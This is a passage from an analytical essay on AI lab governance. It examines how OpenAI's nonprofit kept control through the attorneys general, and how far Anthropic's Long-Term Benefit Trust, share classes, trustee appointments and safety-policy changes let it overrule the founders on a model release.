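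The attorneys general mattered because they supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters and assets in California, so either office could have gone to court to stop a transfer of charitable property on unfair terms. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both offices. The restructuring went through that October. Both attorneys general attached conditions to their decisions not to oppose it.

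### Who preserved the nonprofit's control?

If the directors' commitment to the mission preserved the nonprofit's control, they should have wanted to keep that control before anyone threatened to force them to. The explanation fails this hoop test because the nonprofit's board proposed in its December 2024 plan to give up the power it existed to exercise. The directors may have sincerely believed that a richer charity without control would do more good than a poorer one with it, but even then, they were not the ones protecting the nonprofit's control.

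OpenAI itself cited the attorneys general in explaining its decision. That statement alone is only moderately strong evidence, because a company under investigation has a reason to flatter the officials investigating it. The timing makes it much stronger, because the legal risk of going ahead with the plan grew between December and May, while investor pressure did not ease and opponents of the plan did not gain control of the board.

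Musk's lawsuit probably added to that risk. In March 2025, the judge refused to halt the restructuring but offered an early trial on part of the case, so OpenAI could not be sure of winning when it reversed course in May. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Musk was still asking the court to unwind the restructuring seven months after it was complete. The suit failed at trial because it was filed too late, and it did not produce a ruling that the nonprofit had to keep control.

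The campaigners' influence is harder to separate from the officials'. The campaigners had no power to block the plan, so they must have worked mainly by persuading the attorneys general or embarrassing the company. According to the headline of Bracy's article, the coalition got California to intervene. That may be true, but campaign groups benefit from taking credit, and the attorney general might have acted without the coalition.

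These outsiders would have had little leverage if OpenAI had been an ordinary company, because an attorney general cannot normally stop a business from changing who elects its board. The officials could intervene because OpenAI's founders had put it under a charity, and the law restricts what charities may do with their property. The nonprofit form therefore preserved control through the legal rights it gave public officials, not through the directors' judgment. Without the officials, the nonprofit would probably have lost its control of the company in 2025. Similarly, the need for government consent probably helped the Times directors keep their powers.

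The two episodes are also connected, because the board that proposed to give up control had grown out of the deal that ended the 2023 crisis. Toner and McCauley might have resisted the plan if they had still been directors, although they would have faced the same investors and much the same staff. A study of only the five days of the crisis would miss this possible drawback of the deal, which appeared a year later.

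### What the Foundation has now

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power over who sits on the company's board. Bracy adds that its Class N stock gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles do not define. The agreement with California sets out the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases.

The nonprofit's economic position changed more. The old structure capped investors' profits and entitled the nonprofit to the rest, but the new shares have no cap. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value, both in 2025 and in its 2023 deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. By December 2026, the Foundation was the largest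 charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

This wealth could make the Foundation less willing to use its control. With its 26% stake, it gains or loses $2.6 billion whenever the company's value changes by $10 billion. Holding back a profitable model would reduce the money available for the Foundation's grants, and its directors could tell themselves that approving the release was the charitable choice. Aprill said that for the many directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

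OpenAI has kept some of the people who oversee safety at a distance from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In July, OpenAI had also named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards as it considered a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). These appointments suggest each director's expertise and possible loyalties, but not how any of them would vote on a disputed release.

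The Foundation is better protected than the 2023 board against an attempt to take away its legal rights. California's approval of the restructuring was conditional on commitments from OpenAI, which the state's attorney general can sue to enforce. Bracy reports that the attorney general confirmed in 2026 that an investigation of the company was under way. But the restructuring did little to reduce the pressure that defeated the board in 2023. Employees can still leave for a competitor, which an attorney general cannot prevent, and many of them own shares whose price would probably fall if the Foundation dismissed the company's leaders. Brockman testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion.

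## What do the legal documents show about Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's Trust rests on a private agreement that outsiders could not read until the company filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists it among the filing's 33 exhibits, along with the charter and bylaws, a founders' agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Outsiders can use these documents to audit the Trust's formal power by finding the clause that creates each power, then looking for any clause, often in another document, that lets someone else cancel or get around it.

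### The 2023 design

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic redesigned the committee as a trust, which it announced in 2023. Class T stock lets the trustees elect directors.

Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board in stages: one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic said this would take at most four years. The company said it wanted the delay so that it could correct an untested structure, and because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult. Investors also gained the right to elect one director.

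Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, and must consult the directors and the chief executive about each appointment. This keeps stockholders from picking the trustees, but it also means nobody outside the group can replace trustees who become passive.

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to serve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Trustees who ignored the stockholders entirely would therefore violate the trust's terms.

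The 2023 documents allowed three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. This limit was presumably included because the trustees would then have influence on both sides of the agreement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

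### The argument that the Trust is powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website assessing AI labs' safety practices, focused on the supermajority clause in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority. If a few large investors could reach it together, the trustees could do only what those investors would tolerate. Stein-Perlman did not claim to know that they could, but he argued that the public information was consistent with a powerless Trust and that Anthropic could have ruled this out by publishing the documents.

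He was also puzzled that the company and some groups of stockholders could "enforce" the Trust, while the public accounts did not give the trustees that role. The explanation is fairly ordinary. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so somebody else has to be able to sue, and Delaware's law on purpose trusts lets the agreement name them. They can hold trustees to the trust's purpose but cannot overrule them. This right could still discourage trustees from intervening, because a stockholder who disliked an intervention could claim in court that the trustees had failed to consider investors' interests.

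Delaware law can also make it harder for stockholders to weaken the Trust, because a company's board generally has to propose a charter change before stockholders can vote on it. Once the trustees had elected a majority of the directors, those directors could refuse to propose such a change. But this protects only the powers set out in the charter. The rule does not cover a private trust agreement, which can have its own amendment procedure.

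The size of the supermajority matters more than either reply. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarizes an older version of Anthropic's charter that gave two routes for changing the Trust's powers. One required 85% of the total voting power, up from 75% in an earlier phase. Holders of just over 15% of the votes could have blocked such a change, so a few large investors could not easily have abolished the Trust. The other route required 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders, among other conditions. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the article by its lawyers mentioned the route that depended on the founders. Stein-Perlman was therefore right that outsiders could not judge the Trust from the company's descriptions, although investors may have been less of a threat to it than the founders.

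An auditor also has to check which version of a document a claim refers to. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the charter as amended that September and found no clause letting stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. The writer concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

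### Five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganized its stock when it went public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes. In the table, the "general vote" covers matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
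| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

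The single Class F share is the largest change from the 2023 design. It gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own about 10% of Anthropic. They could give away most of that, as they have pledged to do, and keep the same share of the vote. The company also cannot dilute the Class F share by issuing more stock.

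Four founders, a majority, can direct the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A founder can lose their place in the group by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

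These rules could make the Trust more powerful over time, because its strongest counterweight is temporary. But once the Class F share lapses, the directors will be divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Unless a company's charter provides otherwise, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. An outsider should therefore check whether the trustees can still remove their directors at will after that change. If they can't, they might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who disagreed with them but had done nothing wrong.

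### What the Trust controls

The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the founders' share and the Class A shares elect the other three. The founders' share carries no votes in electing the Trust's four. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against treating the founders' voting power and the Trust's power to elect directors as percentages of the same vote. The founders can win any general stockholder vote but cannot remove any of the Trust's directors.

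The Trust's seats give it a four-to-three majority on the board, which it loses if one of its directors is absent. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks ties, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant in October 2026, so its three directors could all vote against the other three and still lose, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have the deciding vote. The vacancy weakened the trustees' position without any change to the documents, though they can prevent this outcome by filling the seat.

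The charter that loops read gives the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, but no power to veto them. The trustees can use that notice to question or replace the directors. Anthropic's 2023 announcement also described a right to notice. Popular AI adds that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, instead described the Trust as able to block important decisions.

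The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements, including having an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. The company has told regulators and investors that the Trust has this control, so it would find it awkward to argue otherwise later. But the same status gives a founder a formal role in finding board candidates, and the trustees' independence will depend partly on how far they look beyond the committee's suggestions.

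### Who can overrule the Trust?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E stock, and the founders cannot use their 50.1% of the general vote to abolish the Trust on their own. The older thresholds of 75% and 85% come from a charter written before the founders' and employees' share classes existed, so they are not a reliable guide to the present rule. An audit of the Trust today would need to take the required votes from the trust agreement and the charter that took effect when Anthropic went public.

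The founders' share would change the effect of a threshold even if the percentage stayed the same. Suppose ending the Trust still took 85% of the votes, counted in the new general vote. The founders would have 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside investors could not reach 85% against the founders' wishes, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. Under such a rule, the Trust's protection from investors would depend on the founders' continued support.

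The employees' role creates a similar dependence. Rijo reports that holders of Class E stock lose it, and the vote that comes with it, if they go to work for a competitor. Many of the remaining holders presumably chose Anthropic because they care about safety, and they may be harder to win over than investors. But they also work for the founders, and those who own Class A shares would lose money if an intervention by the Trust hurt the company.

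An auditor should look for voting power that the table of share classes leaves out. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies, which are agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities. The proxies could help him in any vote that counts Class A shares.

The older voting agreement also matters because loops inferred from the charter that the Trust was a party to it. Such an agreement can commit a stockholder to vote in a particular way, so the trustees might have had less freedom to choose directors than the charter suggested. Rijo's list of exhibits includes the stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Companies often end or replace such agreements when they go public. To be sure the trustees are now free to choose, an outsider would have to confirm that the old agreement has ended and that the stockholders' agreement contains no similar commitment.

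### Who can go to court?

If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can sue to enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough, according to Morley and colleagues, the Trust's lawyers. They mention no similar right for employees, the public or any government official. In their account, the Trust has no outside enforcer like the attorneys general who helped preserve the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. If the founders, large stockholders and trustees all preferred an inactive Trust, nobody else would have a clear right to object.

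The trustees have better protection if someone ignores their choice of directors. The Trust is a stockholder, and Delaware law lets any stockholder ask the state's Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat. The Ben & Jerry's directors spent months in litigation while their parent company removed them. A dispute about whether the Trust had properly elected a director would be much narrower than theirs, and a court could probably settle it faster.

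However, the trustees could not use the special lawsuit for public benefit corporations, because the Trust's one share, which has no economic rights, would not meet the minimum holding required to bring it.

### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and all seven founders want to release it, but the four directors the Trust elected think the safety tests are inadequate. All the board seats are filled, and the rule on ties is the one loops described.

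The release starts as a management decision. As Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker, nothing in the prospectus explicitly requires such a question to go to the board, so the directors might not hear about it. The Trust's right to advance notice may not help them, because letting customers use a model on Anthropic's own systems is probably not a "transfer" of the model. The board has a safety and risk committee, and in October both its members were directors the Trust had elected. They could ask about the release, but only if they knew about it.

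The four directors can vote to order management to hold the model back, since a board has authority over the company's business. Unless one of the other three directors joins them, all four must vote together, so the founders need to persuade only one of the four. If one of them abstained, the vote would be tied and the chief executive could approve the release. If each of the four independently had a 90% chance of voting against the founders, the chance that all four would do so would be 66%.

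Suppose the board votes four to three against releasing a model and the chief executive releases it anyway. The four directors can dismiss him, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but customers will be using the model in the meantime. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo any harm already done. If management needed the board's approval before a release, the model would stay unreleased during a dispute. Without that rule, the directors have to act before the release to stop it.

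The founders might first use the general vote, which lets them replace any of the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. This would not change the result, because they cannot remove the other four. They also cannot outnumber those four by adding seats, because the charter reserves a majority of the board's authorized seats for the Trust's directors. A charter amendment would normally have to start with the board, where the same four directors could block it.

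The bylaws, which set rules such as how directors call meetings and how many must attend, are a less obvious risk. Delaware law generally lets stockholders vote to change a company's bylaws, although the charter can make this harder and the bylaws may not contradict it. An auditor should check whether the founders could use their 50.1% to change a procedure that the four directors rely on. Once Magnum could decide who was eligible to serve on Ben & Jerry's board, it did not need to take away the board's formal powers.

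The founders could also ask the trustees to remove the four directors, or one of them. The trustees are free to refuse, but they might agree if they thought the directors had misread the tests or were damaging the company for little benefit. The founders have an advantage in persuading the trustees, because they know far more about the model and see the trustees regularly. They could also point out that the Trust's purpose includes the stockholders' financial interests.

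If the trustees refuse, the founders can ask the employees to join them in overruling the Trust. Anthropic's employees could do this through a formal procedure and keep their jobs, whereas OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave to get their way. Having a vote might make a collapse less likely, but it would also make it easier for employees to side with the founders. The founders would still have to explain to hundreds or thousands of people, including some who had worked on the tests, why they wanted to remove a safety body during an argument about safety.

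Even if the founders were sure to win an override, organizing it would take time, and the model could stay off the market in the meantime. The Trust's directors could therefore delay a release even without the power to block it permanently. A delay of a few weeks may be enough if the disagreement is about unfinished tests, but it would be much less useful if the directors thought the model should never be released.

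If the directors agreed with the founders and only the trustees objected, the trustees could not order the company to stop. They would have to remove some of their directors, find replacements willing to oppose the founders, and wait for the new board to vote. No other stockholder has to approve the replacements, because only the Trust holds Class T stock. But removing directors before successors are ready would leave the founders with a majority on the board, at least briefly. The trustees should probably keep a list of candidates, so that successors are ready, but the documents that give them the power to elect directors do not guarantee that they have one.

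### Testing the claim of power

Each of these findings is a hoop test of the claim that the Trust could make Anthropic hold back a model the founders want to release.

| What must be true if the Trust has this power | Result |
|---|---|
| The trustees can choose a majority of the board without anyone else's consent | Passed, if no voting agreement binds them |
| The founders cannot remove the Trust's directors by winning a general vote | Passed |
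| Outside investors cannot end the Trust by themselves | Passed while the founders' share exists, if a general vote decides |
| The founders and employees together cannot overrule the Trust | Failed |
| Management must bring a disputed release to the board | No explicit requirement in the prospectus |

The Trust cannot always prevail over the people who run Anthropic, but its directors can stop a release against the founders' wishes if they learn about it in time, all vote the same way, and can count on enough employees not to support an override. Stein-Perlman's suspicion that the Trust has no power at all is therefore hard to maintain now. Mowshowitz still expects the founders to run the company for as long as their share lasts. He may be right, but the founders do not have the votes to control the board, so his prediction depends on how directors and trustees behave.

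The documents provide almost no evidence for or against that prediction. The same charter and trust agreement could govern trustees who were ready to dismiss directors over a dangerous release or trustees who would never consider it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but whether it could use that power depended on who held the seats. At Anthropic, the trustees decide who holds four of the seven board seats.

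## What do appointments, vacancies and departures show about the trust's independence?

No clash between Anthropic's trustees and its founders has become public, which makes the trustees' independence hard to judge. Scholars have the same difficulty with central banks and courts, which seldom defy their governments openly. A central bank that never clashes with the finance minister may be so independent that the minister has stopped pressing it, or so obedient that they never disagree. Researchers have therefore studied how long the people who run these institutions keep their jobs and why they leave, and compared this with their legal guarantees.

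### Central banks and courts

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 points, including who can dismiss the bank's governor, who settles disputes over policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. To measure independence in practice, it counted how often the governor changed. If a country replaces its governor more than once every four or five years, its governors spend less time in office than many governments do, which suggests that they keep their jobs only as long as politicians want them to.

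Central bank law and practice often differed. Argentine law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by custom governors resigned when the government changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where high turnover of governors was associated with higher inflation. Part of that link may run the other way, since governors can lose their jobs because of high inflation. Cukierman and colleagues also warned that low turnover does not necessarily show independence, because an obedient governor may stay for decades.

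Feld and Voigt found a similar gap between law and practice for the highest courts in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003). They built one score from 12 features of the law and another from eight facts about practice, such as whether judges served their full terms, whether their pay kept its value, and whether other branches of government carried out their rulings. Across 57 countries, economic growth was associated with independence in practice but not with independence in law. This may be because richer or calmer countries find it easier to leave their judges alone, but the legal texts were still a poor guide to how courts operated.

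These studies could compare dozens of countries over decades. The Trust has a record of only about three years, its trustees serve one-year terms, and it has no outcome measure like inflation that would show whether its independence had any effect. The studies' cutoffs therefore don't apply to the Trust, but an outsider can collect the same kinds of facts about it.

### The trustees

| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
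|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first five | 5 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

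In 2023, Anthropic described the Trust as having five members, but it has not had five since that December. Up to Stubbs's appointment, its seats were empty about 30% of the time. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has tracked the appointments, wondered whether investors had voted to shrink the Trust. It seems they had not, because Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs was filling one of two open seats.

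Five trustees left during roughly 11 years of combined service, or about one for every two years of service. That is about twice the turnover rate that Cukierman and colleagues treated as a warning sign for central bank governors. But their measure is meant to detect governments that push governors out, and there is no public evidence that anyone pushed out a trustee. Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, left to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Christiano took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had concluded their terms, and published warm statements from both. Those statements are weak evidence of why they left, since a company is unlikely to publish bitter ones.

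The vacancies are harder to excuse because the trustees choose their own colleagues. Two of the five seats were empty for about 14 months from April 2024. Some delay is natural, since few people know enough about the subject, have no stake in any AI company and will take the job. But three trustees are easier to persuade than five, and if one of them is ill or undecided, a dispute with the founders may depend on two people.

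### The directors

The Trust could elect one director from the start. According to Longterm Wiki, it first did so on May 29, 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. This was eight months after the company announced the arrangement.

| Date | Change | Trust-elected directors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
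| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | Probably 3 of 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

The deadline for the Trust's majority was September 2027, but fundraising milestones could make each seat available earlier, and the 2023 announcement did not give the amounts. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the trustees filled their second and third seats promptly or left them empty for months.

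Anthropic announced the Trust's majority on the board when Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22. His seat was still empty four and a half months later, on October 7, when loops urged the Trust to fill it. The Trust therefore had no majority while the company was preparing to go public and the board faced some of its most important governance decisions.

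Loops presumed that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. If so, his resignation is mildly reassuring, as Matheny's was. The long vacancy matters more than the reason for it, because the Trust needs nobody's consent to elect a director. However, investors' lawyers may have advised against adding one during a flotation. The trustees may also have been content with three directors because they did not expect to need a fourth vote.

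There is also some doubt about whether the 38-day majority was real. Anthropic announced that the Trust had chosen Kreps and Hastings, but it made no such announcement when Liddell joined. After an exchange with Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic who had suggested that the Trust might be powerless, Kingston thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as one of the Trust's four. Loops inferred from the September 2026 charter that common stockholders elect both Amodeis, which leaves Liddell as the Trust's choice. That is probably right for the present board, but it does not prove how the company counted in April. A Trust majority that depended on a founder would have been much less useful in a dispute with the founders.

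### Who knows about AI risk?

Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks for years. Since April 2024, the Trust has had no trustee whose career was in AI safety research. Yet Anthropic told investors that the Trust is meant to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise".

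The trust's current members cover the other fields well. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair and only remaining original trustee, runs a global health organization. Fontaine heads a national security think tank and, according to Anthropic, has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs is an astrophysicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology.

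The directors are similar. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the charity Open Philanthropy, was stepping down from the board when Kreps joined. The Trust's later choices have all been experienced executives. Anthropic noted that Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy White House chief of staff. He and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to KSL. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience judging whether the evidence about a product is good enough to release it. But drug regulators have checked his judgment, and neither he nor Liddell could easily tell whether Anthropic's researchers had run the right tests on a model.

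Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is mainly a criticism of its competence, and a trustee who doesn't understand machine learning can still stand up to the company. Bernanke, for example, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so he presumably takes the danger seriously. But competence also affects independence, because trustees who cannot evaluate a safety test themselves have to rely on someone who can, and the most readily available experts work for Anthropic.

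### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026. He had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, which gave him more experience in AI policy than most of the other trustees. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Anthropic had good reasons to hire him that were unrelated to the Trust. It needed someone who knew courts, diplomacy and government, and he had run the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The move also does not look planned, because when he became a trustee he expected to return to Stanford in July 2026 to lead two programs.

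Even so, the other trustees have seen Cuéllar go from overseeing Anthropic to a senior job there within seven months. The rule against trustees having a financial stake in the company covers only what they have now. A trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders, and may not notice its influence. This matters even if Cuéllar acted impeccably. To judge his conduct, an outsider would need to know when he and the company began to discuss the job, and whether he stepped back from the Trust's business at that point. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave would remove most of the problem, but it would make some candidates harder to recruit.

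Bernanke's appointment also mixed the roles of overseer and adviser, though less seriously. Anthropic wrote that he would contribute his insight to the company's economic research. Working with staff could teach him things that managers would not volunteer. He could also come to see the researchers as colleagues and find it harder to vote against them.

### How far does the record move the estimate?

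The likelihood ratios in this table are rough guesses. A ratio above 1 suggests the trustees would defer to the founders in a serious dispute, and a ratio below 1 suggests they would decide for themselves.

| Fact | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long vacancies on the Trust and the board | Suitable people without conflicts are scarce | Nobody involved was eager for a stronger Trust | 2 |
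| No AI safety researcher as trustee since April 2024 | Trustees mostly need judgment about institutions | The founders face no expert challenge | 1.5 |
| Cuéllar's move to Anthropic | The company needed his experience | Trustees may hope for jobs | 2 |
| Appointment of Bernanke and Stubbs | Both have reputations to protect and no need of the company | Famous names reassure investors | 0.67 |
| A majority on the board 17 months before the deadline | The trustees wanted to use their power | The company wanted the matter settled before its flotation | 0.75 |

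The vacancies are in one row because they probably have the same cause. Kreps's resignation has no row of its own because the reason for it is uncertain and directors resign from both kinds of Trust.

The ratios multiply to about 3, so an observer who began with even odds that the trustees were independent would end with a probability of 25%. Treating Cuéllar's move as uninformative would raise that to 40%, and doubling its ratio to 4 would lower it to 14%, but all of these figures are far from proof.

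The appointments of Bernanke and Stubbs are some evidence of the trust's independence, because a founder who wanted pliable trustees could have suggested less eminent ones. Daniela Amodei also praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. But eminent people can be deferential too, particularly outside their own subject. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for the role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Because the first trustees chose the next ones, the founders' influence may have continued after the first trustees left.

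### The Trust's own commentary

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the trustees a rare chance to address the public. Anthropic assesses its own progress under five headings, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely. A two-page closing commentary from the Trust follows, before the appendix. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that the report explains how the company defines success and that she would not expect anyone to take its progress on faith.

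This arrangement gives the company the first say on what counts as success. Independent trustees might respond by proposing their own measures, such as how many serious safety findings reached the board before a release. Such a measure would be valuable even in a friendly commentary because, unlike general support for the mission, it could be checked. The company plans to publish a report every year, so readers could see in 2027 whether the trustees had applied it.

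Criticism would be stronger evidence of independence if it named a decision, and stronger still if it recorded that the trustees had advised against something the company then did. But even independent trustees have good reason to object in private if they want managers to confide in them, and the commentary appears in the company's own publication, around the time investors read about its flotation. Suppose an independent Trust would publish a disagreement of this kind in 20% of its commentaries and a deferential Trust in 2%. Finding a disagreement would then multiply the odds that the Trust is independent by ten. A polite commentary would barely change the odds, because 80% of commentaries from an independent Trust and 98% from a deferential Trust would contain no such disagreement.

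### Did the Trust approve the founders' share?

The trustees' view of the plan to give Anthropic's founders supervoting shares would reveal more about the trust's independence than their view of any other decision so far. The plan became public on August 18, 2026, when *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. The public reporting does not make clear whether anyone asked the trustees to approve the plan or what they thought of it.

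At least one of the directors the Trust elected may have supported the necessary charter change. If the board voted on it while Kreps's seat was empty, the Trust and the stockholders had three directors each. Two of the stockholders' three were Dario and Daniela Amodei, who stood to gain from the share. That conflict of interest should have kept Dario Amodei from breaking a tie, so with everyone present the proposal would have needed the support of at least one of the Trust's directors. This inference fails if the company did not treat the founders' interest as a conflict, or if one of the Trust's directors was absent.

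Trustees could have supported the founders' share without betraying the Trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described the investors' power to end the Trust as a "kill switch". The founders' share probably took that power away from outside investors just as thousands of new ones were about to arrive. Trustees who feared Wall Street more than they feared the founders could reasonably have welcomed this, even if it left them more dependent on the founders and employees.

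Both independent and deferential trustees could therefore have accepted the share, so its approval is weak evidence about which kind Anthropic has. Drafts of the terms would be more informative. The final terms give the founders no vote on the Trust's directors and let the founders' share lapse once too few of them remain. If an early draft lacked those limits and the trustees insisted on adding them, that would be the best evidence so far that the trustees can get the founders to accept terms the founders had not offered.

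## What do changes to published safety policies show?

The safety rules that labs set for themselves are public, and so are most changes to them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic knows what the trustees thought of the founders' share. A rule that doesn't hinder a company can stay the same for years. Once it threatens to delay a model, managers have a reason to change it. Changes need approval, so each revision is a small, real test of the people who approve it.

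Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under this policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The trustees can therefore advise against a change but cannot veto it, although the directors they elect can vote against it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leaders make decisions and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

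### How to read a change

An outsider can first check whether a change loosened or tightened the rule, and whether it came before or after the rule began to bind. A loosening made years before a rule could matter is more likely to be an honest correction than one made the week before. An outsider can also check whether the company announced the change or left others to find it, since announcing a loosening exposes the company to criticism. A recorded objection from a director or trustee would show that someone with influence had resisted the change.

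No director or trustee is known to have objected publicly to any of the changes below, so the table covers only the other three questions.

| Change | Direction | Timing | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, May 2024: gives up public benefit status | Looser | Unclear | Found 15 months later |
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests models every six months, not three | Looser | After missing a deadline | Announced |
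| Anthropic, March 2025: drops promise to define the next level's tests early | Looser | Seven weeks before it would have mattered | In the policy's changelog |
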